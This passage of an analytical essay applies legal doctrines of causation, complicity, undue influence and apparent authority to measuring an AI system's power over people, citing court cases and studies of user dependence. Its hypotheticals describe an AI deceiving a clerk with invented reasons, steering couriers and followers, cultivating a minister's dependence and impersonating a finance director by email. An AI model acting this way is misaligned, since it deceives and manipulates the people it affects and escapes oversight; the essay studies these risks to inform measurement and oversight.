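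The clerk knows more about her act than the courier does about his, but she relies on the false reason to decide whether to pay. Suppose she would approve 5 of 100 possible payments if she knew the true reasons, and 60 if the AI could invent reasons for them. Then 55 of the 60 depend on her false beliefs, so nearly all of the AI's power over her comes from the lie. Both can be reliable intermediaries, but on these invented figures the AI would keep most of its power over the courier if he learned the truth and lose most of its power over the clerk if she did.

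The clerk's failure to make a phone call does not change this much. Although Cogan's mistake was unreasonable, the court still treated Leak as the person who had used him. A careless clerk may deserve her employer's criticism, but she knows no more about the payment than a careful clerk whom the AI has also deceived. If anything, her carelessness increases the AI's power, because the AI can rely on her not to check.

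A measure of power does not need the requirement of a guilty mind. Courts need it because they are deciding whom to punish, and a person who honestly passes on a false reason doesn't deserve the punishment of a fraudster. For an AI system, the measure instead requires that outcomes vary with the system's aim. Suppose an AI misreads an invoice and gives the clerk a false reason to make a payment, and she pays. The AI was not steering her towards that payment, but the mistake shows that she will pay on a false reason, and a system with a different aim could use that.

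### People who partly know

Most intermediaries know part of the plan they are helping to carry out. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car full of terrorists to a country inn. He knew that they intended some kind of violent attack but not whether they would use a bomb or guns. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because the attack was one of the crimes he had expected. He knew too much to be an innocent agent, but his partial ignorance left the choice of weapon to the others.

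An AI can therefore still have power over a person who is no longer innocent. A courier who knows that a parcel is part of some fraud, but not which fraud, may be guilty of helping with it. The AI can still choose which fraud he helps with, though it has less freedom than with a courier who knows nothing, because it can't use him for anything worse than he would accept. The law has to decide whether he is guilty, but a measure of the AI's power can vary with how much he knows.

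Deliberate ignorance is a harder case. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Mexico offered a man $100 to drive a car across the border. The man noticed a hidden compartment, which held 110 pounds of marijuana, but didn't look inside. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because someone who is aware of a high probability that he is carrying drugs, and avoids finding out, counts as knowing. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule, but exempts a person who actually believes otherwise. Krook accepts that hired workers who take a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty on this basis.

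Some of the jobs on RentAHuman would put workers in this position. In one listing that Mehta and Deshkumar describe, a requester offered $60 an hour for someone to pose as another person in job interviews and daily work meetings, and asked for discretion. Anyone who took such a job would already know most of what was wrong with it. A related listing from the same requester drew 72 applications.

For measuring power, deliberate ignorance should count as ignorance, even though the law treats it as knowledge. A courier who chooses not to look inside the parcel leaves the AI as free to choose its contents as one who suspects nothing. He may even be more useful, because an unsuspecting courier might stop if he noticed something odd, while this one has decided not to notice. Telling him what he is carrying is a good test of whether the AI depended on his ignorance. If he then refuses, his ignorance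 had been keeping him cooperative. If he delivers the parcel anyway, the AI never needed to hide the plan from him, and its power over him comes from the fee.

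## Acting through a person who knows and chooses

A courier who learns what is in the parcel and delivers it anyway is no longer an innocent agent. The follower is even further from being one, because he knows what the AI is aiming at, wants the same thing and campaigns for it unpaid. English and American law would normally treat the campaigning as his own act, but it may still be part of the AI's power.

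### The free act

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this principle in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze spreads the flames, the man has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the forest fire. Hart and Honoré called the stranger's act free, deliberate and informed. Lawyers, and most other people, normally don't trace an outcome back past such a *free act*.

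They also distinguished causing an event from giving someone a reason to act. When one person gets another to do something by talking to him, the listener understands what the speaker said, treats it as one of his reasons, and forms his intention only afterwards. The speaker also wanted him to do it, unless he was merely giving advice. None of this requires a regular connection like the one between heat and boiling water. A man may lend his sister his car because she asks, and refuse her next week in the same circumstances.

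Hart and Honoré were explaining acts that had already happened, so they didn't need regularity. A measure of power does need it, because it concerns what an AI could get people to do next.

Glanville Williams made a similar point in 1989, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quotes in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). He wrote that someone who urges you to do something may make it "very much more likely" that you will, but does not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

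The House of Lords applied the principle strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a solution of heroin, filled a syringe and handed it to Bosque, who lived in the same hostel. Bosque injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of supplying the drug and of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects himself and dies, the judges answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." They accepted that the law makes exceptions for people who are young or vulnerable, and for duress, deception and mistake.

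*Field* concerned how much a person must know for an act to count as informed. Benjamin Field had pretended for years to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, who changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died in October 2015 after taking strong whisky and a sedative. The jury found that Field had been there and had intended him to die. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed because he didn't know Field's intention.

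A different panel of the same court disagreed in April 2026. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and there was no evidence that Field's deception was the reason he drank it. Secretly giving him the sedative would have been a straightforward basis for a murder charge, but the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether Field did so. According to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, the Supreme Court later agreed that the conviction was unsafe. Lord Leggatt said that the effects of alcohol do not depend on the intention of the person who pours it. Field faces a retrial.

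English law can therefore treat an act as free even if the person doesn't know what somebody else hopes to achieve by it. The follower does know what the AI is aiming at, so his act easily counts as free. But the ruling doesn't mean Field had little influence over Farquhar, who had let him move in, gone through a betrothal ceremony with him and changed his will.

### Why the law needs complicity

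If nobody causes another person's free act, a man who persuades his friend to burn down a shop has not caused the fire. Kadish argued in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" that this is why criminal law needs a separate doctrine of complicity. The friend commits the arson, and the persuader shares the guilt because he intentionally encouraged it. He can be an accomplice only if the friend commits a crime. Kennedy couldn't be Bosque's accomplice, because Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself.

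Complicity deals with influence over people who choose for themselves, but it is not a reliable test of power because it doesn't require the influence to make a difference. *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951) concerned a London concert by the American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins, who had been allowed into Britain on condition that he not work. The owner of a jazz magazine bought a ticket, attended and wrote about the concert enthusiastically. The court upheld the owner's conviction for aiding and abetting the performance, though Hawkins would presumably have played without him.

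Kadish thought encouragement was enough for complicity if it *could* have contributed to the crime, because nobody can prove what a free person would have done without it. That is a sensible rule for a criminal court, but anyone measuring power still has to estimate what the person would have done. Without that estimate, every admirer in an audience would count as having power over the band.

### Control over a responsible person

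German law can attribute an act to somebody behind the person who freely did it. In *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* (1963), a book on perpetration and control over the act, Claus Roxin argued that the principal offender is whoever controls the crime. People can control a crime by committing it themselves or by dividing the essential tasks with others. They can also control the person who commits it, through coercion, that person's mistake or an organisation.

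The best-known case about a mistake is the Cat King case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1988. A woman and her accomplice had convinced a suggestible policeman that an evil being called the Cat King threatened humanity. The woman was jealous of her former boyfriend's wife. She and the accomplice told the policeman that millions would die unless he killed the wife as a sacrifice. When he objected that killing was forbidden, they assured him that the commandment did not apply to a divine mission. He went to the wife's flower shop and stabbed her from behind, but she survived.

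The policeman was guilty of attempted murder because he knew he was trying to kill someone and could have realised that it was wrong. But the court also upheld the convictions of the other two as principals who had acted through him, because they had deliberately created his false belief and used it to start and steer the attack.

The Sirius case, which the same court decided in 1983, is often discussed alongside it. A man told a young woman who trusted him completely that he came from the star Sirius. He said she could move on to a higher life by leaving her body and waking up in a new one, which was waiting in a red room by Lake Geneva. She insured her life in his favour, got into a bath and dropped a hairdryer into the water. When that failed, he spent hours giving her further instructions by telephone. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder because he had hidden from her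 that she would be killing herself.

Hart and Honoré could accept the Sirius decision, since the woman's act was not informed. She was in much the same position as the clerk who believes a false reason for a payment. The Cat King case is harder to fit into their account. The policeman understood what he was doing well enough to be guilty of it, but the court still found that others controlled him.

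Control through an organisation doesn't require a mistake. Roxin developed the idea around the time of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. A commander in such an organisation can rely on his orders being carried out even if each subordinate is free to refuse, because someone else will replace anyone who does. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice used this reasoning against members of East Germany's National Defence Council over the killing of people who tried to cross the border. It held them liable as principals even though the guards who killed on their behalf were also responsible.

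International law has a similar rule. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, traces the theory to the German doctrine of the "man behind" and notes that the court first explored it in 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. In 2014 the trial judges declined to convict Katanga on this basis because the prosecution had not proved that his militia was organised in a way that ensured it would carry out his orders automatically. They convicted him of contributing to the crimes instead.

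Some German scholars object that a person can't be fully responsible for an act and also be somebody else's instrument, so they would rather call the commander an instigator. German law allows the same punishment for instigators as for principals, so the dispute is largely about which label better describes the commander's position. Roxin's label is more useful for measuring power because it depends on how reliably the commander gets results, whereas an instigator may have succeeded through luck with one willing person.

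An AI system could have this kind of control without an army. Even if most volunteers would freely refuse a request, one will probably agree if the AI can ask enough of them. In the same way, a lie that rarely works will fool somebody if enough clerks receive it.

### A chatbot and a man who already had a plan

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

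Chail formed the intention to kill the Queen before he began talking to the chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic, and applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to her. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. The chatbot therefore didn't give him his reason for acting, in Hart and Honoré's sense.

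Only some of the chatbot's messages supported the plan. Earlier in December, when Chail said that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target sooner, it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it told him that it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

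Two psychiatrists thought the chatbot might have encouraged Chail. Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, considered him particularly vulnerable to encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, said the chatbot's supportive replies "may have served to bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions.

Hilliard recorded these opinions but made no finding that the chatbot had caused the offences or strengthened Chail's resolve. He found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. He also accepted that Chail abandoned the plan when he remembered the chatbot's message that his purpose was to live. That finding closely follows what Chail told the police two months later, so it is not strong evidence of what stopped him. Still, the clearest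 effect on conduct that Hilliard attributed to the chatbot's words was that Chail abandoned the attack.

The case is weak evidence that the chatbot had power over Chail. He would quite likely have gone to Windsor without it, though perhaps on a different day, and its replies mostly went along with whatever he seemed to want. But if one remembered sentence did stop him, a system that steadily pursued an aim might have had a large effect on a man in his condition. His psychosis also makes him a poor example of someone acting freely, although Hilliard found that his responsibility was "significant" despite it, and sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital.

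### How people divide causality between a person and an AI

Hart and Honoré claimed to be describing common sense, so what people think is relevant to their claim. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far the person and the AI system had each caused the losses, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

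In the first study, 50 people read about a user who simply asked an AI to make money, which the AI chose to do by hacking. They rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42. The second study recruited 159 people and compared three versions of the story. The third recruited 160 and swapped the roles. The AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking.

| Story | Causality: person | Causality: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
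|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack; AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks AI for money; AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to hack; person does it | 83 | 57 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks person for money; person chooses hacking | 92 | 25 | 94 | 25 |

These are averages, and some of those for the role-swapped stories differ by a point or two between the paper's text and its tables.

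The story in which the AI tells a person to hack the accounts is closest to the follower case. Participants rated the person as the greater cause, as Hart and Honoré would expect, but they still gave the AI 57, well above zero. They also thought the losses would have been nearly as unlikely without the AI's instruction (31) as without the person's act (23), a difference that was not statistically significant. So people don't seem to think that a deliberate human act removes the causal role of whoever asked for it.

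When both parties intended the hacking, participants gave the person the higher rating, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, and so less able to depart from its instructions. That may be reasonable when deciding whom to blame, but judging power the same way would lead people to underestimate an AI whenever a human was involved. The AI's ability to get the accounts hacked doesn't depend on how autonomous people think it is.

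Two further studies, with 160 participants each, added another party to the story. In one, a developer had ignored or skipped safety tests. Including the developer led participants to rate the user as less of a cause, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In the other study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the illegal means, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78 versus 69), although the model directed the tool step by step. People may underestimate the causal role of anything that acts through something else.

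All these ratings are of fictional stories, which left out why the person obeyed the AI and whether he shared its aims. The ratings can't show how much power an AI would have over a real follower.

### Whether the follower's acts count

The argument for not counting the follower's acts as part of the AI's power is that the follower acts freely, and a free act breaks the chain of causation.

The claim that a free act breaks the causal chain is about blame. Williams said that a voluntary act starts a new chain "within the doctrine of responsibility", and he granted that persuasion can make the act much more likely. In *Kennedy*, Lord Bingham warned against applying causation mechanically "without regard to the context in which the question arises". A court deciding who killed Bosque has to stop tracing causes somewhere, or it would have to convict everyone who ever influenced him. A developer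 who wants to know what an AI can get done doesn't have that reason to stop at the first person who acts freely.

Suppose a general commands an army of volunteers who believe in the war and know exactly what they are fighting for. Each soldier acts freely when he fires. The general probably has more power than one whose conscripts fight only because he threatens to shoot them, since he doesn't need to use men to guard his own troops. But if free acts never counted as part of someone else's power, he would have less.

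The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that a party's power includes only what that party legally counts as having caused. The general is a counterexample to that assumption.

The follower acts freely, since the case rules out deception and dependence. He might not be acting freely if the AI had spent a year isolating him from everyone who disagreed with it. But a person can be free in the law's sense and still be easy for someone else to direct, so we can't use his freedom to measure the AI's power over him.

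Counting everything a follower does as the AI's power would also be a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people campaign against a new airport alongside an AI that opposes it, and 700 of them would have campaigned even if the AI had never existed. Another 100 joined because its arguments convinced them, and would stop if it changed sides. The remaining 200 would campaign for whichever side it took. The AI's power over these people would be zero under the argument from free acts and 1,000 under a simple headcount.

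Both figures are wrong. The AI has a good deal of power over the 200, because what they do depends on its aim. It has less over the 100, because it could have left them unconvinced but couldn't have used them for any other cause. It has no power over whether the 700 campaign, though it may have some over how they do it. If they all go to whichever town it suggests, its power is like that of the general, who chooses where his soldiers attack even though he didn't make them willing to fight.

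The best reply in defence of the argument is that counting willing supporters as part of someone else's power denies that their acts are their own. People who march for a cause have usually thought about it, and they would resent being told that someone else was exercising power through them. The complaint also matters politically, because governments have often dismissed protesters as the tools of an agitator.

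An act can be entirely one person's own even if another person was able to bring it about. In the Cat King case, the court held the policeman fully liable as a perpetrator and also held the two people behind him liable. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study gave the person a rating of 83 and the AI 57, and the two ratings did not have to add up to 100. Saying that an AI has power over the 200 campaigners does not reduce their responsibility for what they do. The claim is a prediction that they would change sides if the AI did, and they may be more independent than that.

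The reply is right about the 700. They chose the cause without the AI, so their decision to campaign doesn't count as the AI's influence under a measure that starts from the default.

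## Undue influence over a person who depends on the adviser

The follower acts freely partly because nobody has deceived him and he doesn't depend on the AI. Nobody has deceived the minister either, and every recommendation he signed was sound. But he has come to depend on the adviser, and courts sometimes don't treat a dependent person's decision as fully their own. Under the private-law doctrine of *undue influence*, a court can set aside a person's gift or contract if influence undermined their independent judgment, even if they understood and intended it. The court doesn't have to find that anyone lied to them.

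The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). In 1868, when Miss Allcard was 26 and had just inherited money from her father, a priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the poor. She joined, vowed poverty and obedience, and gave the superior, Miss Skinner, nearly everything she owned. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 for the return of her money. Reporting on the first hearing in February 1887, The Spectator described her as unusually intelligent and said she had taken good advice, though not legal advice.

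The trial judge rejected Allcard's claim, relying mainly on her original decision to join the sisterhood and on early advice from her brother, a barrister (Allen 2022, *Allcard v Skinner*). The Court of Appeal looked instead at her position in 1874, when she gave the railway stock that was still in dispute. It found that nobody had put pressure on her beyond the ordinary discipline of the sisterhood, and that the superior had not kept the money for herself. But members could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent, and the superior could not prove that Allcard had made the gifts independently. Allcard lost only because she had waited six years after leaving to ask for the stock back.

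### How a court decides

The leading modern decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which dealt with eight appeals. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had unduly influenced her.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of undue influence. *Actual* undue influence involves overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and the complainant has to prove it. *Presumed* undue influence arises from a relationship in which one person has so much influence over another that the second tends to agree to whatever the first proposes. In these cases the complainant doesn't need to prove any particular act of persuasion, but must establish two other things.

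A person who claims undue influence must first show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. For a few relationships, including doctor and patient and solicitor and client, the law presumes this influence and doesn't allow anyone to dispute it. Marriage is not one of these relationships, so a wife has to show that she trusted her husband with her financial affairs.

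She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech in the House of Lords, thought the law would be open to ridicule without this requirement, because it would treat as suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent and every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fee.

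If she establishes both, the court can infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation has to be. This shift in the burden helps people who cannot prove what happened in private. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Lindley said courts had gone this far because the circumstances could make influence impossible to prove.

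The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. Such advice isn't always enough, because someone can fully understand a transaction and still act under another person's influence. The court therefore asks whether the advice had what Lord Nicholls called an "emancipating effect". Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* argued that solicitors' advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. The House of Lords nevertheless allowed banks to rely on a solicitor's confirmation in ordinary cases, and accepted that some wives would still sign under undue influence.

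A year later, the England and Wales Court of Appeal showed in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) how little the stronger party needs to have done for a court to set a gift aside. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, gave £297,005, nearly 92 per cent of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who looked after him. The trial judge found that the gift was entirely Pritler's idea and that he had been thinking about it for almost a year. But nobody told him how much his investments were worth, or that cashing them in would create a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had about £27,000 in cash left. The court set the gift aside, and one judge quoted a textbook's explanation that the problem in such cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

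### Dependence or wrongdoing

Legal scholars disagree about why courts intervene in these cases. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in "On the Nature of Undue Influence" (1995) that courts intervene because the weaker party's excessive dependence on the other has impaired her ability to decide for herself, even if the other party behaved properly. Critics such as Rick Bigwood reply that courts intervene because the stronger party has wrongly exploited the weaker one.

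Several decisions support Birks and Chin. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton said that the court acts on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient has acted wrongfully. The Court of Appeal took the same view in a later case about a gift, according to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*. Allen describes an Australian case, *Hartigan*, in which a woman gave her family home to a Hare Krishna community. Its founders had told her beforehand that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching on giving. The court still found undue influence, though it is hard to see what the founders did wrong apart from accepting the house.

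The critics can point to *Etridge*, where Lord Nicholls said that undue influence has a "connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused their influence. The law on third parties also supports them. If a wife's dependence on her husband were enough to set aside her guarantee, she should be able to set it aside whether or not the bank had any reason to suspect a problem. Traditionally she could do so only if the bank knew of the husband's conduct. The modern rule is more favourable to her, but it still protects a bank that takes reasonable steps.

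Neither theory explains all the cases. A defender of the wrongdoing theory can say that Pritler's neighbour should have made sure he got advice, but failing to do so is a very slight wrong. Cotton's appeal to public policy doesn't quite match Birks and Chin's theory either, because the policy he had in mind was to prevent people from abusing relationships of influence.

Only the dependence theory applies directly to an AI system that has no intentions. It concerns how the minister makes decisions, which researchers can find out without knowing anything about the system's motives. The wrongdoing theory requires someone to have taken unfair advantage of him, which such a system can't do in the ordinary sense. The developer might have done wrong if it trained the system to make users dependent. But the minister could become just as dependent on a system whose developer had done nothing wrong.

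Dependence can be evidence of power, but it is not the same as power. Pritler depended on his neighbour, but on the trial judge's findings she did not steer him towards the gift, and he might have made it regardless of what she wanted. A court can set the gift aside anyway because the doctrine is partly a precaution. His dependence is evidence that she could have got him to do other things if she had tried.

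### How many people depend on AI advisers

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question so far. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on scales from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings in a validation set were within one level of a human's.

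The scales covered three ways a conversation could disempower a user. The AI might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express their values. In a typical example of the third, users asked the AI what to say to a romantic partner and sent its words unchanged. Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent.

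Sharma and colleagues also rated two things that resemble a relationship of trust. Under *authority projection*, a user treats the AI's judgment as superior to their own. Under *reliance and dependency*, a user struggles to function without the AI. Some users with severe reliance consulted the AI before almost every action, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Conversations with more authority projection or reliance were more likely to contain signs of actual harm to the user's judgment, such as regret at having sent a message that the AI wrote. This correlation doesn't show that either one causes the harm, because people who are already struggling may both rely more on an AI and make more decisions they regret.

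About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and less than 1 per cent of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the more disempowering ones got a higher share of positive ratings than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in which users sent ratings. If users like being told what to do, a developer who trains a system on their approval may unintentionally make them more dependent on it.

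These figures probably miss most dependence like the minister's. The researchers saw only single conversations and couldn't follow anyone over a year. They usually detected actual harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their rates of 0.048 per cent for distorted beliefs and 0.018 per cent for distorted actions as lower bounds. They also don't count deference as disempowerment unless it leads someone to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that conflict with their values. By that definition, a minister who signs only sound recommendations may not be disempowered. This is a reasonable way to study harm to users, but it can't measure power that an AI has but hasn't misused.

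How an AI behaves also affects how much people depend on it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models for six behaviours that support *human agency*, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. Language models wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored the replies out of ten. For comparison, 468 people also scored some of the replies.

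One of the behaviours is leaving important decisions to the user. In each test, an imaginary user asks the AI to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently declined to decide, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the AI to decide, such as the user's stress. Across all six behaviours, support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at respecting users' unusual values.

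Each test consists of one message and one reply, so the benchmark can't show whether a model encourages dependence over months. It also measures what the AI does, not how people respond. A model could score perfectly on important decisions and still advise a minister who signs everything, because he might ignore its suggestion that he think for himself. The benchmark's creators accept that people disagree about what supports agency, and they discourage using the scores as a ranking.

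### Applying the test to the minister

To show a relationship of trust in the minister case, one could look at how often he now rejects the AI's recommendations, how long he spends reading them, and whether he still asks anybody else for advice. Lord Nicholls endorsed the view that courts should ask how much trust one person has placed in another, not whether their relationship belongs to a particular type, so the AI doesn't need the title of adviser.

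The minister's relationship with the AI should be assessed again for each important decision, because dependence can build up gradually, as in Oberman's example of the driver who stops checking directions. A later section covers the mathematics of this. The minister may object that he chose the AI freely and checked its work carefully at first. Allen criticises the trial judge in *Allcard* for accepting a similar argument, because it fixes the analysis at the start of a relationship whose influence may grow. The Court of Appeal was right to examine the donor's condition at the time of the gift.

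Most of what the minister signs won't call for an explanation. If the AI recommends repairing a bridge that engineers have declared unsafe, the ordinary motives of a transport minister are enough to explain his signature. But an order does call for an explanation if it gives the AI access to every citizen's tax records, makes it the only source of briefings for his department, or abolishes the team that audits it. Such orders widen the AI's own access or role, much as Allcard's gifts enriched the sisterhood. They may still be good decisions, but somebody should have to show that the minister would have made them without depending on the AI.

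A test based only on benefits to the AI would miss a system that used its influence to change policy but never sought a larger role. A decision should therefore also call for explanation if it departs greatly from what the minister previously wanted. If he campaigned for ten years to build a hospital and then signs a recommendation to cancel it, he may have learned that the site floods, or he may have stopped making up his own mind. The second is possible even if the recommendation is sound. As Lord Nicholls noted, a transaction can result from undue influence without being disadvantageous, though people rarely complain about transactions that turn out well.

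Once both conditions hold, a measure of power could count the decision as the AI's unless its developer or the government shows otherwise. This presumption is still needed when the AI's exchanges with the minister are on record, unlike the conversations in *Allcard*, because a transcript shows only what each of them wrote. If he replied "agreed" 200 times, the transcript doesn't show whether he thought about each recommendation or agreed out of habit.

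The best evidence against the presumption of undue influence would be independent advice from somebody who has seen the original documents, doesn't owe their job to the AI and can tell the minister what the decision would change. An official who has read only the AI's summary can't give such advice. The advice must also be capable of changing the minister's mind. If his officials objected to 20 recommendations and he signed all 20 without discussing the objections, the advice did not free him from the AI's influence.

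The law's second condition is less useful for measuring how much power the AI has in total. Courts need it so that they don't undo millions of ordinary transactions, but an adviser has the same influence over a minister on days when it recommends nothing unusual. The condition is more useful for choosing which decisions to investigate. In a year with 200 recommendations, only six might widen the AI's role or reverse the minister's policy, and a small staff could examine those six thoroughly.

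### Advice from a second AI

A busy minister might ask another AI to check the first one's recommendations. This would be quick and cheap, but the second AI may make the same mistakes if both systems come from the same developer or learned from similar data. Suppose the second AI misses 10 per cent of unsound recommendations in general tests. It might still miss 80 per cent of the first AI's, because both are prone to the errors behind them. A developer should therefore test the second AI on the first one's actual mistakes.

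Advice from a human isn't necessarily independent, because independence depends on how the advice was produced. An official who has used the same AI for a year may have adopted its assumptions, while an AI that a rival company trained on different data might notice something the whole department overlooks.

An excellent second AI can reduce the first AI's power by stopping the minister from signing the first AI's unsound recommendations. But if he does whatever the second AI tells him, he just depends on that one instead. In *Allcard*, the sisterhood's defence would have been no stronger if Miss Allcard had first consulted another superior she had also vowed to obey.

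### When the adviser is better

The minister may have good reason to depend on the AI. Suppose he would decide correctly in 80 cases out of 100 alone, while the AI's recommendations are sound in 95. If he can't tell which five are unsound, overruling the AI will usually make things worse, so the sensible policy is to sign them all. People reasonably rely on doctors and pilots for the same reason.

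This is a good objection to treating all dependence as a defect in the minister's judgment, and "excessive" in Birks and Chin's account has to be read with it in mind. But the AI's influence can still count as power. The law presumes that doctors have influence over their patients even though patients are usually right to trust them. A minister who sensibly signs all 100 recommendations also signs the five unsound ones, and he would go on signing for some time if the AI's aims changed.

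His reasons for depending on the AI hold only as long as its advice stays good, so he needs a way to notice if it gets worse. He could have his staff check a random sample of the recommendations without using the AI. If one recommendation in ten became unsound, a sample of 30 would include at least one unsound recommendation about 96 per cent of the time. The staff would need to recognise it when they examined it closely, which gets harder the further the AI's ability exceeds theirs.

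## Apparent authority and the adviser who directs a decision-maker

A minister's officials carry out the orders he signs because he is the minister, whether or not he wrote them. If he signs whatever an AI recommends, the officials carry out the AI's recommendations on his authority. Agency law deals with people who act, or seem to act, with someone else's authority. Company law has a separate test for outsiders who direct a board without sitting on it.

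### Actual and apparent authority

American lawyers often look up agency law in a Restatement, a summary of the rules that courts apply. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines *agency* as a relationship in which two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.

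An agent has *actual authority* if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. She has *apparent authority* if a third party reasonably believes that she is authorised and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did.

Suppose a company tells its suppliers that Anna handles its purchasing, then privately tells her not to spend more than £10,000 on any order. She orders £15,000 of steel from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. Anna has no actual authority for the order, because she knows about the limit, but she has apparent authority, so the company must pay. If a stranger had phoned the supplier and claimed to be the company's buyer, the company would not normally have to pay, however convincing he was. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency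 "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent."

A related rule, estoppel, also depends on the company's own conduct. The company can be liable if it carelessly caused the supplier's mistake, or if it knew about the mistake and did not take reasonable steps to correct it.

The Restatement describes apparent authority as a power the agent holds. Anna, for example, can commit her employer to a purchase it has forbidden. A company that lets an AI system place its orders may give the system a similar ability, which a measure of the system's power should include.

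The rest of the doctrine is harder to apply to AI. Courts developed it to protect people like the supplier, who can't see a company's private instructions. Courts ask whether the supplier's belief was reasonable, but people also obey because of unreasonable beliefs. The doctrine also requires a principal with legal capacity, which an AI system doesn't have. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, explains that a computer program can't legally be an agent either, even when it acts as a go-between.

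### Speaking for an AI and speaking as somebody else

Suppose a human follower of an AI tells 500 other supporters that the AI wants them to boycott a bank, and they do it because they trust the AI and believe he speaks for it. If the AI had nothing to do with this, the follower is using its reputation to get what he wants, and the boycott is not part of the AI's power. But if the AI had told the supporters that he spoke for it, and he had accurately passed on its request, the boycott would show that the AI had power over them. It is therefore useful to check whether the AI's own conduct led the supporters to believe that he spoke for it.

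It isn't sufficient, though, because a spokesman the AI chose may start inventing instructions. The law might hold a human principal to a rogue spokesman's promises, to protect the people who believed them. But supporters who follow his inventions are doing what he wants, so the AI has less control over them than before.

An AI can also get people to obey it by seeming to be somebody else. Suppose the clerk receives an email written by an AI but sent from her finance director's address, telling her to pay an invoice. She pays because the finance director is entitled to give that order. The AI has *borrowed authority*, meaning people do what it asks because they think the request comes from a person or institution in charge.

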